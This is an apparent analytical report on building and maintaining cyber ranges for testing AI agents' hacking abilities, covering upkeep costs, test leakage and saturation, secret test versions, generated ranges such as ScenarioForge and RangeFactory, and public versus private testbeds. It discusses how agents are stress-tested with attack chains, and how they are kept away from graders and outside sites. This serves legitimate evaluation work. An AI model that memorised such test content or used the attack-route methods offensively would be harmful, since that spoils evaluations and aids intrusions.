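The National Cyber Range held no events from about 15 August to 31 October 2016, according to its own slides. Staff used the time to replace hardware and software and to prepare for a periodic security inspection. The Test Resource Management Center had taken over the range almost four years earlier, and the prototype was about five years old. Running four events at once, the range could have held about 11 events of that year's average length during the eleven-week pause. It received its new approval to operate in February 2017.

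By May 2017, the Office of the Secretary of Defense was already planning to replace more computers that were nearing the end of their life or of their manufacturers' support. The 2016 refit may have left some older machines in place, or planners may have started early because defence budgets take long to approve.

A testbed could avoid a long closure by replacing a few machines at a time. It could also rent computers from a commercial data centre, which would replace them as needed and include the cost in the rent. Renting is harder for secret work, because the data centre would need security approval too.

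### Keeping the copy up to date

If the water company replaced its mail program a year after the range staff copied its network, the machines on the range would still work perfectly. But a red team might reach the pumps on the copy through a flaw the company no longer has, and miss one that came with the new program.

Military testers have a similar problem with models of enemy weapons. In its fiscal 2025 report, DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, warned that rival powers were developing weapons faster than testers could produce reliable models of them. Companies also struggle to keep copies of their own networks current. Ghanem suggests that good copies are rare because engineers would rather spend the time securing the real network.

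Old software can be useful in a range, since real organisations run plenty of it. *ScenarioForge* (Acosta, Kotal and Piplai, 2026) describes a system that builds exercises from a catalogue of vulnerable programs. Of the catalogue's 242 packages with publicly numbered flaws, 97 (40%) have flaws on the US government's list of those that attackers have exploited. A range should probably keep some of these flaws even after better-run companies have fixed them.

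But old software can be hard to keep running. In *RangeFactory*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to turn 257 vulnerable programs into reusable parts for cyber ranges. They failed with 18 (7%) because files needed to build the program were missing or the attack did not work reliably. A range that downloads its parts again for every event can therefore break without anyone changing it. Staff can prevent this by saving complete copies, but new computers may not run them. Acosta and colleagues had to find substitutes for some packages that would not start on their machine's type of processor.

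### Using up a test

A test can also lose its value while its software is still current. One cause is leakage. Ghanem notes that people who enter public hacking competitions like to publish their solutions, so a model may have read the answer during training. The other is saturation, which happened to The Last Ones about a month after AISI published its first study of the range. A new version of equal difficulty can fix leakage, but saturation requires a harder test.

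Cyber ranges for people offer little guidance here, because a test stays useful much longer for human trainees than for AI agents. Military cyber teams must pass a joint exercise every year to stay certified, according to DoD OIG. Between exercises, people forget details and move to other jobs, and recruits who have never seen the network replace them. When one team finds the way to the pumps, the other 132 teams don't automatically learn it.

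Every copy of a new AI model has the same skills, and its successor will usually be better. Developers can also train models on records of earlier attempts. Jiang and colleagues collected 5,541 such records, about half of them successful attacks, partly so that others could train agents on them. If a developer did, the team's ranges would be a much weaker test of that agent.

Evaluators can still use a solved range to test weaker models or measure how much a successful attack costs, and they can add defenders to it. But the range can no longer show how much more the best models could do.

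### Reusing parts and hiding answers

The National Cyber Range's staff reuse parts of earlier environments, and its parent programme keeps a shared online store of test tools, lessons learned and information about earlier tests, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense. Reuse saves work only if someone maintains the parts. Otherwise, a copied office network from 2016 will bring ten-year-old software into every new exercise that uses it.

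Ranges can share this work if they use common standards. In fiscal 2017, the National Cyber Range planned to make the software that specifies its environments compatible with other ranges. If two ranges can read the same specification, one can repair a faulty mail server and the other can use the repair. A common format also makes it easier to move old environments to a new system.

To protect a test from leakage, evaluators can publish one version and keep others secret. If a model succeeds in 80% of runs on the public version but only 55% on an equally hard secret version, it has probably learned something specific to the public one. With 100 runs on each version, a gap of 25 points is about four times the expected random error. With only 10 runs, the gap is little more than the error and could easily be chance. The evaluators would also need evidence that the versions are equally hard,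 such as similar scores from older models that could not have seen either.

Secret versions still become less useful with use, because a developer that runs the model in its own data centre receives everything the agent reads. Evaluators would need the developer to agree not to train on this material, or they would have to treat each secret version as public once a model has attempted it.

Changing details between runs makes answers harder to memorise. A program can give the water company's machines new names, addresses and passwords each time. This stops an agent from reusing a password, but not from remembering that the file server is the way in. Changing the route itself offers more protection.

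Jiang and colleagues varied the network around each attack route as well as the route itself, placing each route in four networks with about 7 to 50 visible machines. From the smallest network to the largest, the success rates of the four models they tested fell by about 10 percentage points, and the agents used 51–74% more tool calls. Evaluators who vary network size therefore need to give every model the same mix of sizes.

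The number of versions can also exaggerate a collection's variety. Jiang and colleagues produced 1,148 working ranges, but these contain only 287 different routes. Each route uses three vulnerable programs, from a pool of 213:

287 routes × 3 programs ÷ 213 ≈ 4 routes per program

A model that learned to exploit one program would have a head start on about four routes. Ghanem sees another weakness in ranges that software assembles from interchangeable parts. They tend to lack a coherent story in which, for example, a document on one machine reveals how another part of the network works.

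### Can AI models build the environments?

AI models can write plausible descriptions of networks, but the files they produce often don't work. *AgentCyTE* (2025) attributes this to models' poor grasp of how the parts of a network depend on each other, and feeds the results of each attempt back to the model so it can correct the files.

Acosta and colleagues measured how much this kind of support helps. They gave models 50 written requests for networks, some with firewalls or vulnerable programs. ScenarioForge lets the model propose a network, then checks each part against a catalogue of working software and repairs mistakes. For comparison, the researchers asked GPT-5.6 Sol to write the network files directly, with increasing amounts of guidance.

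| Method | Networks that loaded | Requested features included |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Sol, request only** | 4 of 50 | 55% |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol, with an example file** | 28 of 50 | 85% |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol, with full written guidance** | 41 of 50 | 92% |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol in ScenarioForge** | 50 of 50 | 100% |
| **Qwen3.8 in ScenarioForge** | 50 of 50 | 100% |

Qwen3.8 is a fairly small open-weight model, so good checking software mattered more here than the choice of model. But GPT-5.6 Sol on its own could not test or correct its files. An agent that could load each file and read the error messages would probably have done much better than 41.

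A network that loads may still fail when its machines start. When the researchers started the ScenarioForge networks, 47 of the 50 that GPT-5.6 Sol designed worked the first time, as did 46 of Qwen3.8's. The rest worked after another attempt or a change of software.

In a separate test, all 226 exercises in a fixed ScenarioForge set started correctly, typically within a few minutes. This is good evidence that staff can store an exercise and rebuild it later, but weaker evidence about AI design, because the researchers used parts they had already checked and also fixed faults in the software that ran the networks. Their automatic checks confirmed that vulnerable programs were running but did not necessarily attack them.

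RangeFactory's agents first attack each vulnerable program separately and record what access it gives them, such as running commands or only reading files. The system then looks for chains in which each attack provides what the next one needs. Finally, an agent with instructions for each step attempts the whole chain. Of 1,840 ranges that reached this last stage, 1,148 (62%) passed.

Jiang and colleagues examined 200 proposed ranges more closely. In 190, every machine and service started correctly, but the checking agent completed the attack in only 89. After the system diagnosed the failures and let the agent try again, the total rose to 120. Checking only that machines and services started would have let through 70 ranges with no confirmed attack route. On those 190 ranges, even a perfect attacker might have scored as little as 63%, and evaluators could have mistaken failures on broken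 ranges for evidence of safety.

The final check makes mistakes too. When a stronger model retried 150 ranges that the checker had rejected, it completed 12. In a separate review of 150 accepted ranges, 146 had kept the behaviour of the original vulnerabilities. The system can do much of the routine work because these error rates are low and because setting up a range and checking it for the first time took only 16 minutes on average.

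Staff could also rerun the checking agent's attack after every software update. If an update to the water company's mail program accidentally closed the route to the pumps, the failed attack would alert them. Records of past failures also help with new ranges. In RangeFactory's next batch, 21 of 24 known conflicts between programs came back without such records, compared with eight when the records were used.

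A bigger limitation is that RangeFactory accepts only ranges that an AI agent has already completed. The models under test don't get the agent's instructions, though. The best of the four models finished 56% of the ranges when it was told which programs were vulnerable, and 15% when it was given only a starting address and an objective. Those scores leave room for improvement, but the researchers didn't test the leading models of late 2026. A hardened range like Zero Energy, with no planted route, would be much harder to produce this way because there is no known attack for the checker to run.

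Generated ranges can also be out of date from the start, because a network can have the right structure and still not reflect current threats. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists this as an open problem. Despite this problem, the range company SimSpace has introduced a tool that edits ranges in response to plain-language requests, according to Halldale's *New AI Agent Expands Cyber Range Training* (2026). The article gives no figures for how often the edits work.

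### A simple model of upkeep

The yearly cost of upkeep depends on how much a range's equipment and content cost, how long each lasts, and what the staff cost:

annual upkeep = *H*/*L*ₕ + *C*/*L*꜀ + *S*

Here *H* is the cost of a full set of equipment, and *L*ₕ is how many years it lasts. *C* and *L*꜀ are the same for content, and *S* is the yearly cost of staff. Suppose the equipment costs $20 million and lasts five years, a set of environments costs $3 million, and the staff cost $10 million a year. These figures are invented, but they show how the total changes with the life of the content:

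| Content lasts | Equipment | Content | Staff | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3 years** | $4 million | $1 million | $10 million | **$15 million** |
| **1 year** | $4 million | $3 million | $10 million | **$17 million** |
| **6 months** | $4 million | $6 million | $10 million | **$20 million** |
| **3 months** | $4 million | $12 million | $10 million | **$26 million** |

Cutting the life of the content from three years to six months raises the total cost by a third. Content then costs more than equipment, even though a full set of equipment costs almost seven times as much as a set of environments. A training range for people might be near the top of the table, and a testbed for the best AI models near the bottom.

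Automation could offset much of the increase. If it reduced the cost of a set of environments to $1 million, replacing them every six months would cost $2 million a year and bring the total to $16 million. The saving would be smaller if the testbed had to hire more people to check the results.

Content and staff costs are hard to separate in practice. If staff build the environments, their wages belong in *C* or *S*, but not both. Environments also expire at different times, since one may be too easy for the best models while they still can't solve another.

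The model also leaves out the time it takes to build a replacement, which was five months for Zero Energy. If a range like that stays useful for six months, one team can just about keep up by starting the next range within a month of opening the last. If each range stays useful for only three months, the testbed needs two teams working in parallel, however much money it has.

### Finding and keeping the staff

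Few people have all the skills needed to build and maintain a range. The National Cyber Range's workforce covers software, networks, virtual machines, automation and security, according to HigherGov. Building a realistic company network also takes people who know Windows, firewalls and monitoring tools, and some ranges need specialists in industrial equipment. Ghanem thinks many suitable ranges haven't been built because the people who could build them are busy defending real networks, and that this is probably a good thing.

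For years, the Pentagon has had trouble keeping people with related skills. DOT&E reported that the red-team shortage of fiscal 2016 continued the next year. In fiscal 2022, DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* reported "rapid losses of experienced cyber operators to private industry", where they could earn high salaries and work from home. It recommended much higher pay, faster hiring, more remote work and automated testing to relieve overworked teams. The Washington Examiner's *Internal report* describes another report in which DOT&E blamed such losses on low pay and slow hiring.

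More recent figures are mixed. In June 2025, Mark Gorak, who runs the Pentagon's office for working with universities on cyber training, said the Department of Defense was short of more than 20,000 cyber professionals, including 7,000 in essential positions. The department's April 2026 slide deck, *Forging the Future*, reports that it had reduced its average vacancy rate for civilian cyber jobs to 15.25% and its average hiring time to 75 days. Both sources cover the whole department, so they don't show how many posts at its ranges were empty.

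DOT&E's fiscal 2025 report also mentions recent cuts to the testing workforce and the office's plan to study their effects. The office wanted people who understand unusual network protocols, radio links, and the use of AI in attack and defence, in addition to the cloud expertise it had asked for a year earlier. A testbed for AI agents would compete with cyber ranges and AI companies for many of the same people.

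Most of these reports concern attackers and testers rather than the engineers who maintain ranges. At the National Cyber Range, many of the staff work for contractors, which can pay more than the government's salary scales allow. The government still pays for the higher salaries through the contract. In the invented example, a 10% pay rise would add $1 million a year, as much as the testbed spends on content when its environments last three years. Losing an experienced builder could cost more than that if the next range opened months late and the old one could no longer be used to tell the best models apart.

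## Should governments build large shared testbeds for AI agents?

Governments probably should pay for environments that many evaluators can share, but the history of cyber ranges gives less support for putting everything in one large facility. Supporters of public construction can argue that realistic environments cost a lot to build and little to share, that some need information only a state can collect, that people trust a neutral owner's results, and that a public body can keep up with the models. The argument about cost is the strongest, and the one about keeping up is the weakest.

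### Building once for many users

DSIT's *Cyber Range Scenarios for Enterprise Networks* (2025), a contract notice from the British government department that AISI belongs to, lists a price of £999,600 for such environments. The supplier had to design and build company networks in which an AI agent could carry out a complete attack, and provide a working solution to every task, an automatic grader and an estimate of the human skill required.

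Using an environment costs far less than building one. A long run of The Last Ones costs about $85, so 100 runs would cost less than 1% of the contract. If ten evaluators each commissioned their own networks, they would together spend about £10 million, nearly all of it on construction.

Sharing has a cost of its own, because answers leak sooner when more people use a test. Suppose an environment costs *F* to build and stays useful for *L* years with one user. If *n* evaluators each build one, they spend *nF*/*L* a year. If they share one that lasts only *L*ₛ years, they spend *F*/*L*ₛ. Sharing is therefore cheaper whenever

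*L*ₛ > *L*/*n*

If ten evaluators each buy a £1 million environment that normally lasts a year, they spend £10 million a year in total. If they share one that lasts only three months, they spend £4 million a year. Sharing would cost more only if the shared environment wore out in less than about five weeks.

This comparison overstates the savings from sharing, because most of the ten groups would never have built their own environment. If only three would have, building separately would cost £3 million a year, and the shared environment would cost £1 million more. That extra money may well be worth spending, since it would let seven more groups test agents.

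AI evaluators can share more of a testbed than the weapons offices that book the National Cyber Range, because the evaluators mostly want to ask the same questions about each new model.

The best reply is that evaluators can share an environment without sharing a facility. Most environments are files, and anyone with enough computers can run a copy. The AI Security Institute's *Inspect Cyber* introduces a standard way to create and run cyber tests, because teams often rewrote a lot of set-up code for each new one. If evaluators can all run the same files on rented computers, a government needs to pay for the content but not a data centre. The drawback is that anyone who can download the files can also train a model on them. A shared facility makes more sense for things that are hard or unwise to copy, such as special hardware, secret data and the hidden versions of a test.

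### Information that only a state has

Stanley (2026), testifying to a congressional committee about the Pentagon's AI office, said the department offers AI companies something "no private actor can replicate": large amounts of operational data, the constraints of real missions, and live settings for testing. Stanley was arguing for partnerships with industry, and so stressed what the Pentagon had to offer. But the claim is plausible for a warship's network, which no company could copy from public information.

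It is less plausible for ordinary office networks, because clients already hire security companies to break into them. SpecterOps, for example, says it bases its ranges on attacks its staff have carried out for clients. Power grids fall in between. Private companies own much of the American grid, so the government would have to ask for their data or compel them to provide it. Britain paid a private company, Hack The Box, £590,500 to build environments that resemble critical infrastructure, according to DSIT's *Cyber Range Scenarios for Critical National Infrastructure* (2025).

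Secret information doesn't guarantee a good copy, either. DOT&E reports that intelligence agencies had validated only two models of enemy threats for recent shipboard electronic warfare programmes. A copy built from secrets would also have to be kept secret, which would shut out most independent researchers.

States have a clearer advantage in land, airspace and legal permission. In *Army opens premier test ranges to private industry for rapid innovation*, the U.S. Army invites companies to test drones and long-range weapons at Dugway Proving Ground and West Cibola Range, even if they have never had a government contract. The Army also scheduled an event at Camp Grayling in September 2026 to imitate the electronic interference on the battlefield in Ukraine. A small drone company would struggle to find anywhere else to test under those conditions. So a state can let companies beyond its own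 contractors use a facility that only it could provide.

### Would people trust the results more?

A government tester has less of a commercial motive than a company testing its own model, but it may have a political one. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) aims at American dominance in AI, and one purpose of its proposed testbeds is to help researchers bring new systems to market. It also directs CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, to study whether Chinese models repeat the Chinese government's positions. An agency in this situation might hesitate to publish a bad result about an American company, or be too eager to publish one about a Chinese rival.

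The National Cyber Range is publicly owned, but its results aren't easy to check because its customers own the data and decide who sees them. Lincoln Laboratory's 1999 recordings were public, so Mahoney and Chan could show how badly the artificial traffic distorted the scores. Outsiders could judge those flawed results better than they could judge a successful test that nobody can inspect.

DOT&E is a more useful precedent, because it reports on weapons independently of the offices that buy them. Schmidt and Guertin (2025), in *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, describe it as the Pentagon's safety net, but warn that many of its most experienced civilian testers and contractors are being pushed out. A testbed could copy the office's independence, with its own leadership and a duty to publish. It would also need a budget that officials embarrassed by its findings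 can't easily cut.

Private operators claim neutrality too. SpecterOps' *Enterprise-Scale Cyber Ranges for AI Evaluations* advertises a "neutral, independently operated proving ground" that favours no model or vendor. SpecterOps sells to AI developers and governments. Because it has many customers, it has little reason to favour one developer over another, but some reason to avoid upsetting developers in general.

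### Keeping up with the models

Building facilities has been slow. The National Cyber Range's new sites were still unfinished about nine years after work was due to start. Building content can be much faster. DSIT's contract for company networks ran for seven weeks, from 13 March to 30 April 2025, or about 19 weeks counting from the bidding deadline in December. The contract for critical infrastructure took almost nine months from its bidding deadline.

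Even that may be too slow for the best models, since one completed The Last Ones about a month after AISI's first study of it. That model, Claude Mythos Preview, was also the first to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used set of hacking challenges, according to Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*.

Companies haven't obviously done better. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Hack The Box's range for AI has thousands of continuously updated targets. However many there are, they would not help to rank the best models if those models could all break into them. SpecterOps' page describes long chains of attacks on company networks as an area "where current models struggle", but two models have since beaten Zero Energy, which SpecterOps helped to build.

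If nobody can build ranges that stay ahead of models for long, a public body is at no special disadvantage and can still do useful work. A range that models solve after a month still shows when they gained an ability, which is what a government most needs to know. But public ranges remain useful only if the next one is already under construction, so a large grant for one impressive testbed, followed by a small maintenance budget, would be the wrong way to fund them.

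### One facility, a federation or outside firms

The case for public money leaves open who should build the environments and where they should run. Cyber ranges offer examples of three designs:

| | One large facility | Federation of smaller ones | Specialist firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Example** | The original National Cyber Range | The National Cyber Range Complex | AISI's outside builders |
| **Main advantage** | Users share scarce staff and special equipment | Sites can specialise, and one can work while another is closed | Work can start quickly, with people who attack real networks |
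| **Main weakness** | One closure or mistake affects everyone | Members may build the same thing twice | The buyer may be unable to judge the work |
| **Best suited to** | Secret copies of real systems | Different kinds of environment | A steady supply of new tests |

A single facility is simplest to manage, but everyone depends on it. The National Cyber Range's refit in 2016 stopped all events for eleven weeks, and AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the July 2026 incident. A mistake in a shared testbed would do more lasting damage than a pause. The router error in Zero Energy would have affected only one set of results if ten evaluators had each built a range, but on a national testbed it could affect everybody's results.

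A federation reduces this risk and can take in outside members. The U.S. Army's *ATEC accelerating Multi-Domain Operations virtual testing capabilities* describes how the Army's test command connected its network of simulations to the National Cyber Range Complex's site in Orlando. A federation of AI testbeds could work similarly, with one member maintaining office networks and another industrial equipment, provided they all used the same formats.

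The Pentagon's cyber training shows how such an arrangement can fail. *DOD Cyberspace Operations* (2025), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, found that about 500 Pentagon organisations conduct or support cyber operations. The Pentagon had no ready way to identify them all. The auditors sent questions to 134 organisations and then discovered 360 more.

In 2015 a Senate committee urged the Pentagon to adopt a joint, federated model of cyber training and discouraged each service from building its own. The Pentagon put the Army in charge of a shared course for cyber defence analysts and another for planners, but by the time of the audit every service offered its own analyst course. GAO said this was partly because nobody in the office of the Secretary of Defense was checking whether the services followed the joint model. It also found possible duplication among 23 organisations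 that protect Pentagon networks, where more than 2,500 contractors might be doing the same work.

The services had reasons to act separately. The law makes each one responsible for training its own forces, and the Air Force said that Cyber Command's joint standards did not fully meet the services' needs. GAO accepted that some overlap is appropriate, and it examined organisations and courses rather than ranges. Still, testbeds would create the same temptation, because an agency that answers for its own results will want its own office network even if another agency has a suitable one. Common standards make sharing possible, but somebody with influence over budgets has to ask agencies why they aren't sharing.

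Britain has relied on outside firms to build its environments. The supplier of the company networks appears in the notice as "SpecOpsInc" of Seattle, which is probably SpecterOps. The terms are a useful model for other governments. The environments had to work with Inspect, so AISI could run them without the supplier's software. The supplier had to hand over the solutions, which let AISI confirm that the tasks were possible. The supplier also could not try out task details on any AI model that keeps logs, since a developer might later train on those logs.

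Britain also contracts out research. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) records a £5 million contract with Rethink Priorities UK, a research organisation, to help AISI study and test models. The department received 18 bids, 13 of them from small or medium-sized organisations, so many organisations want the work, though the number of bids doesn't show how many could do it well. The contract's final value was twice the department's initial estimate.

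AISI's arrangement is closer to commissioning a range than renting one. Agencies can also rent, as SpecterOps offers dozens of ready-made scenarios and will host them. This would suit a small agency that needs results quickly. But if an AI developer has already rented the same scenario, its model may have learned how to solve it. To prevent this, the agency would need to pay for exclusive use, which would remove much of the saving.

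SimSpace argues that existing cyber ranges are the natural foundation for testing AI. The company is right that these ranges already have realistic networks and isolation, but it sells the product it recommends and presents no test results. The ranges might also have to change a lot, since each National Cyber Range site holds eight events at once, whereas AI evaluators may want a thousand copies of one environment.

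A mixed arrangement is probably the most sensible. A small public body would write the standards, commission environments from competing firms, check them and keep the hidden versions. Existing military ranges could host copies of secret systems. The public body would still need strong engineers of its own. AISI itself decided to leave internet access open in July 2026, and hiring better builders would not have corrected that decision.

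### What governments had planned by late 2026

American plans use words like "testbed", "sandbox" and "proving ground" for different things. In its July 2025 plan, the White House asked the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation (NSF) to invest in testbeds where researchers can try out AI systems in secure, real-world settings, including farms, transport and health care. NSF then awarded a first round of planning grants. According to ExecutiveGov, the recipients include Rutgers, Cornell, and the universities of Maryland and Michigan, and their subjects range from wireless communication to disaster planning. A planning grant pays only for a design, so most of these testbeds may be years away.

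The same plan recommended an "AI & Autonomous Systems Virtual Proving Ground" at the Pentagon, starting with a study of what it would need. Breaking Defense called the idea vague and could not tell whether the White House wanted a physical site or a simulation. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have publicly reported any progress since.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1534 ("Digital sandbox environments for artificial intelligence")* (2025) required the Pentagon to set up a task force on AI sandboxes by 1 April 2026 and brief Congress by 1 August. The sandboxes are meant to let defence staff of any skill level try, build, train and evaluate AI models without touching working systems. Testing whether an agent would attack an outsider is a different task. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes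 a closer match in section 1533, which orders a team to write standards and testing procedures for the AI models the Pentagon uses.

Before anyone builds more sandboxes, the sandbox task force must list the existing ones and match them to the needs that different offices share, which could prevent the duplication GAO found in training. It must also look for ways to simplify security approvals. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. Its AI office created a task force in May 2026, but ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Establishes Task Force to Accelerate GenAI.mil Adoption* describes a 180-day pilot that places technical experts in military units to help them use AI, which is not what section 1534 requires.

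| Plan | Owner | Money | Intended users | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI testbeds** | US Department of Energy and NSF | Over $2 million in NSF planning grants | Researchers and their partners | Universities are planning |
| **Virtual Proving Ground** | Pentagon | No sum named | Not specified | None reported |
| **AI sandboxes** | Pentagon's AI office | No sum named | Defence staff | Task force due April 2026, not confirmed |
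| **Programmable cloud laboratories** | NSF | $400 million | Scientists and engineers | Four-year funding announced |
| **Ranges for AI agents** | Britain's DSIT, through AISI | About £1.6 million in two building contracts | AISI | In use |

Britain has spent far less than the largest American programme, but it has working ranges and published results. The £1.6 million covers only the two building contracts, not AISI's staff, its computing or later ranges such as Zero Energy.

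Governments are spending more on using AI than on environments for testing it. Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* reports that Cyber Command asked for $138 million for AI in fiscal 2027, up from $5 million a year earlier. Some of that would go to "AI assurance", which may involve testing, but the article doesn't mention a testbed.

### Offices, laboratories and markets

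The largest American item, the cloud laboratories, isn't about cybersecurity, but several cyber range methods would still work there and in other fields. Staff can write down exactly what an environment contains, start every run from the same state, record what the agent does, and prevent it from accessing the grader. How well these methods work depends on what the environment is made of.

A simulated office is the easiest case, because it consists mostly of software. Suppose the water company wants an agent to handle its suppliers' invoices. The staff can copy the mail, files and accounts, reset them after each run, and check whether the agent paid the right amount. Simulating the people would be harder. If two invoices disagree, the agent should ask a clerk, and the clerk has to give a sensible answer. A crude imitation of the clerk would do in a cyber range exercise, because an intruder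 heading for the pumps might never deal with her. The invoice task depends heavily on her answers, and cyber ranges simulate people worse than anything else. Grading is also harder when the agent deals with people, because several very different replies to an angry customer might all be good, whereas a payment is either right or wrong.

The NSF programme will fund a national network of programmable cloud laboratories, where scientists can control automated equipment remotely. But staff can't copy a laboratory environment a thousand times. If an agent's experiment takes six hours, 1,000 runs take 250 days on one machine running continuously, or 25 days on ten. Washing equipment and replacing chemicals also takes longer than deleting a virtual machine. Experiments vary for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as a bad batch of a chemical, so testers need more of these expensive runs.

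One solution is to do most runs in simulation and repeat a sample on real equipment. DOT&E similarly wants a simulated range for testing autonomous weapons, with the option to include real hardware. If agents' plans succeed in the simulation but fail in the laboratory, testers know the simulation is too easy. Isolation carries over more easily from cyber ranges to laboratories. A gateway can reject instructions for a dangerous mixture before they reach the equipment, just as a filtered connection stops an agent from posting on an outside website.

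Simulated markets are easy to isolate and reset because the money is fake. But the environment consists of other traders, who may also be AI agents, so an agent's profit depends on who else is trading, just as the attackers' scores in the tests by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues depended on the defender. Using recordings of real prices doesn't solve this problem, because recorded prices don't change in response to what the agent buys.

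Markets also make a large test look more precise than it is. Suppose testers run 1,000 agents in 20 markets of 50, and prices collapse in 4 of the 20. All 50 agents in a market experience the same collapse, so the testers have 20 observations of it, not 1,000. The standard error, a measure of how far chance typically moves a result, is

√(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 20) ≈ 9 percentage points

Treating the 1,000 agents as independent would give 1.3 points, about a seventh of the correct figure. To actually achieve that precision, the testers would need 1,000 separate markets with 50,000 agents in total.
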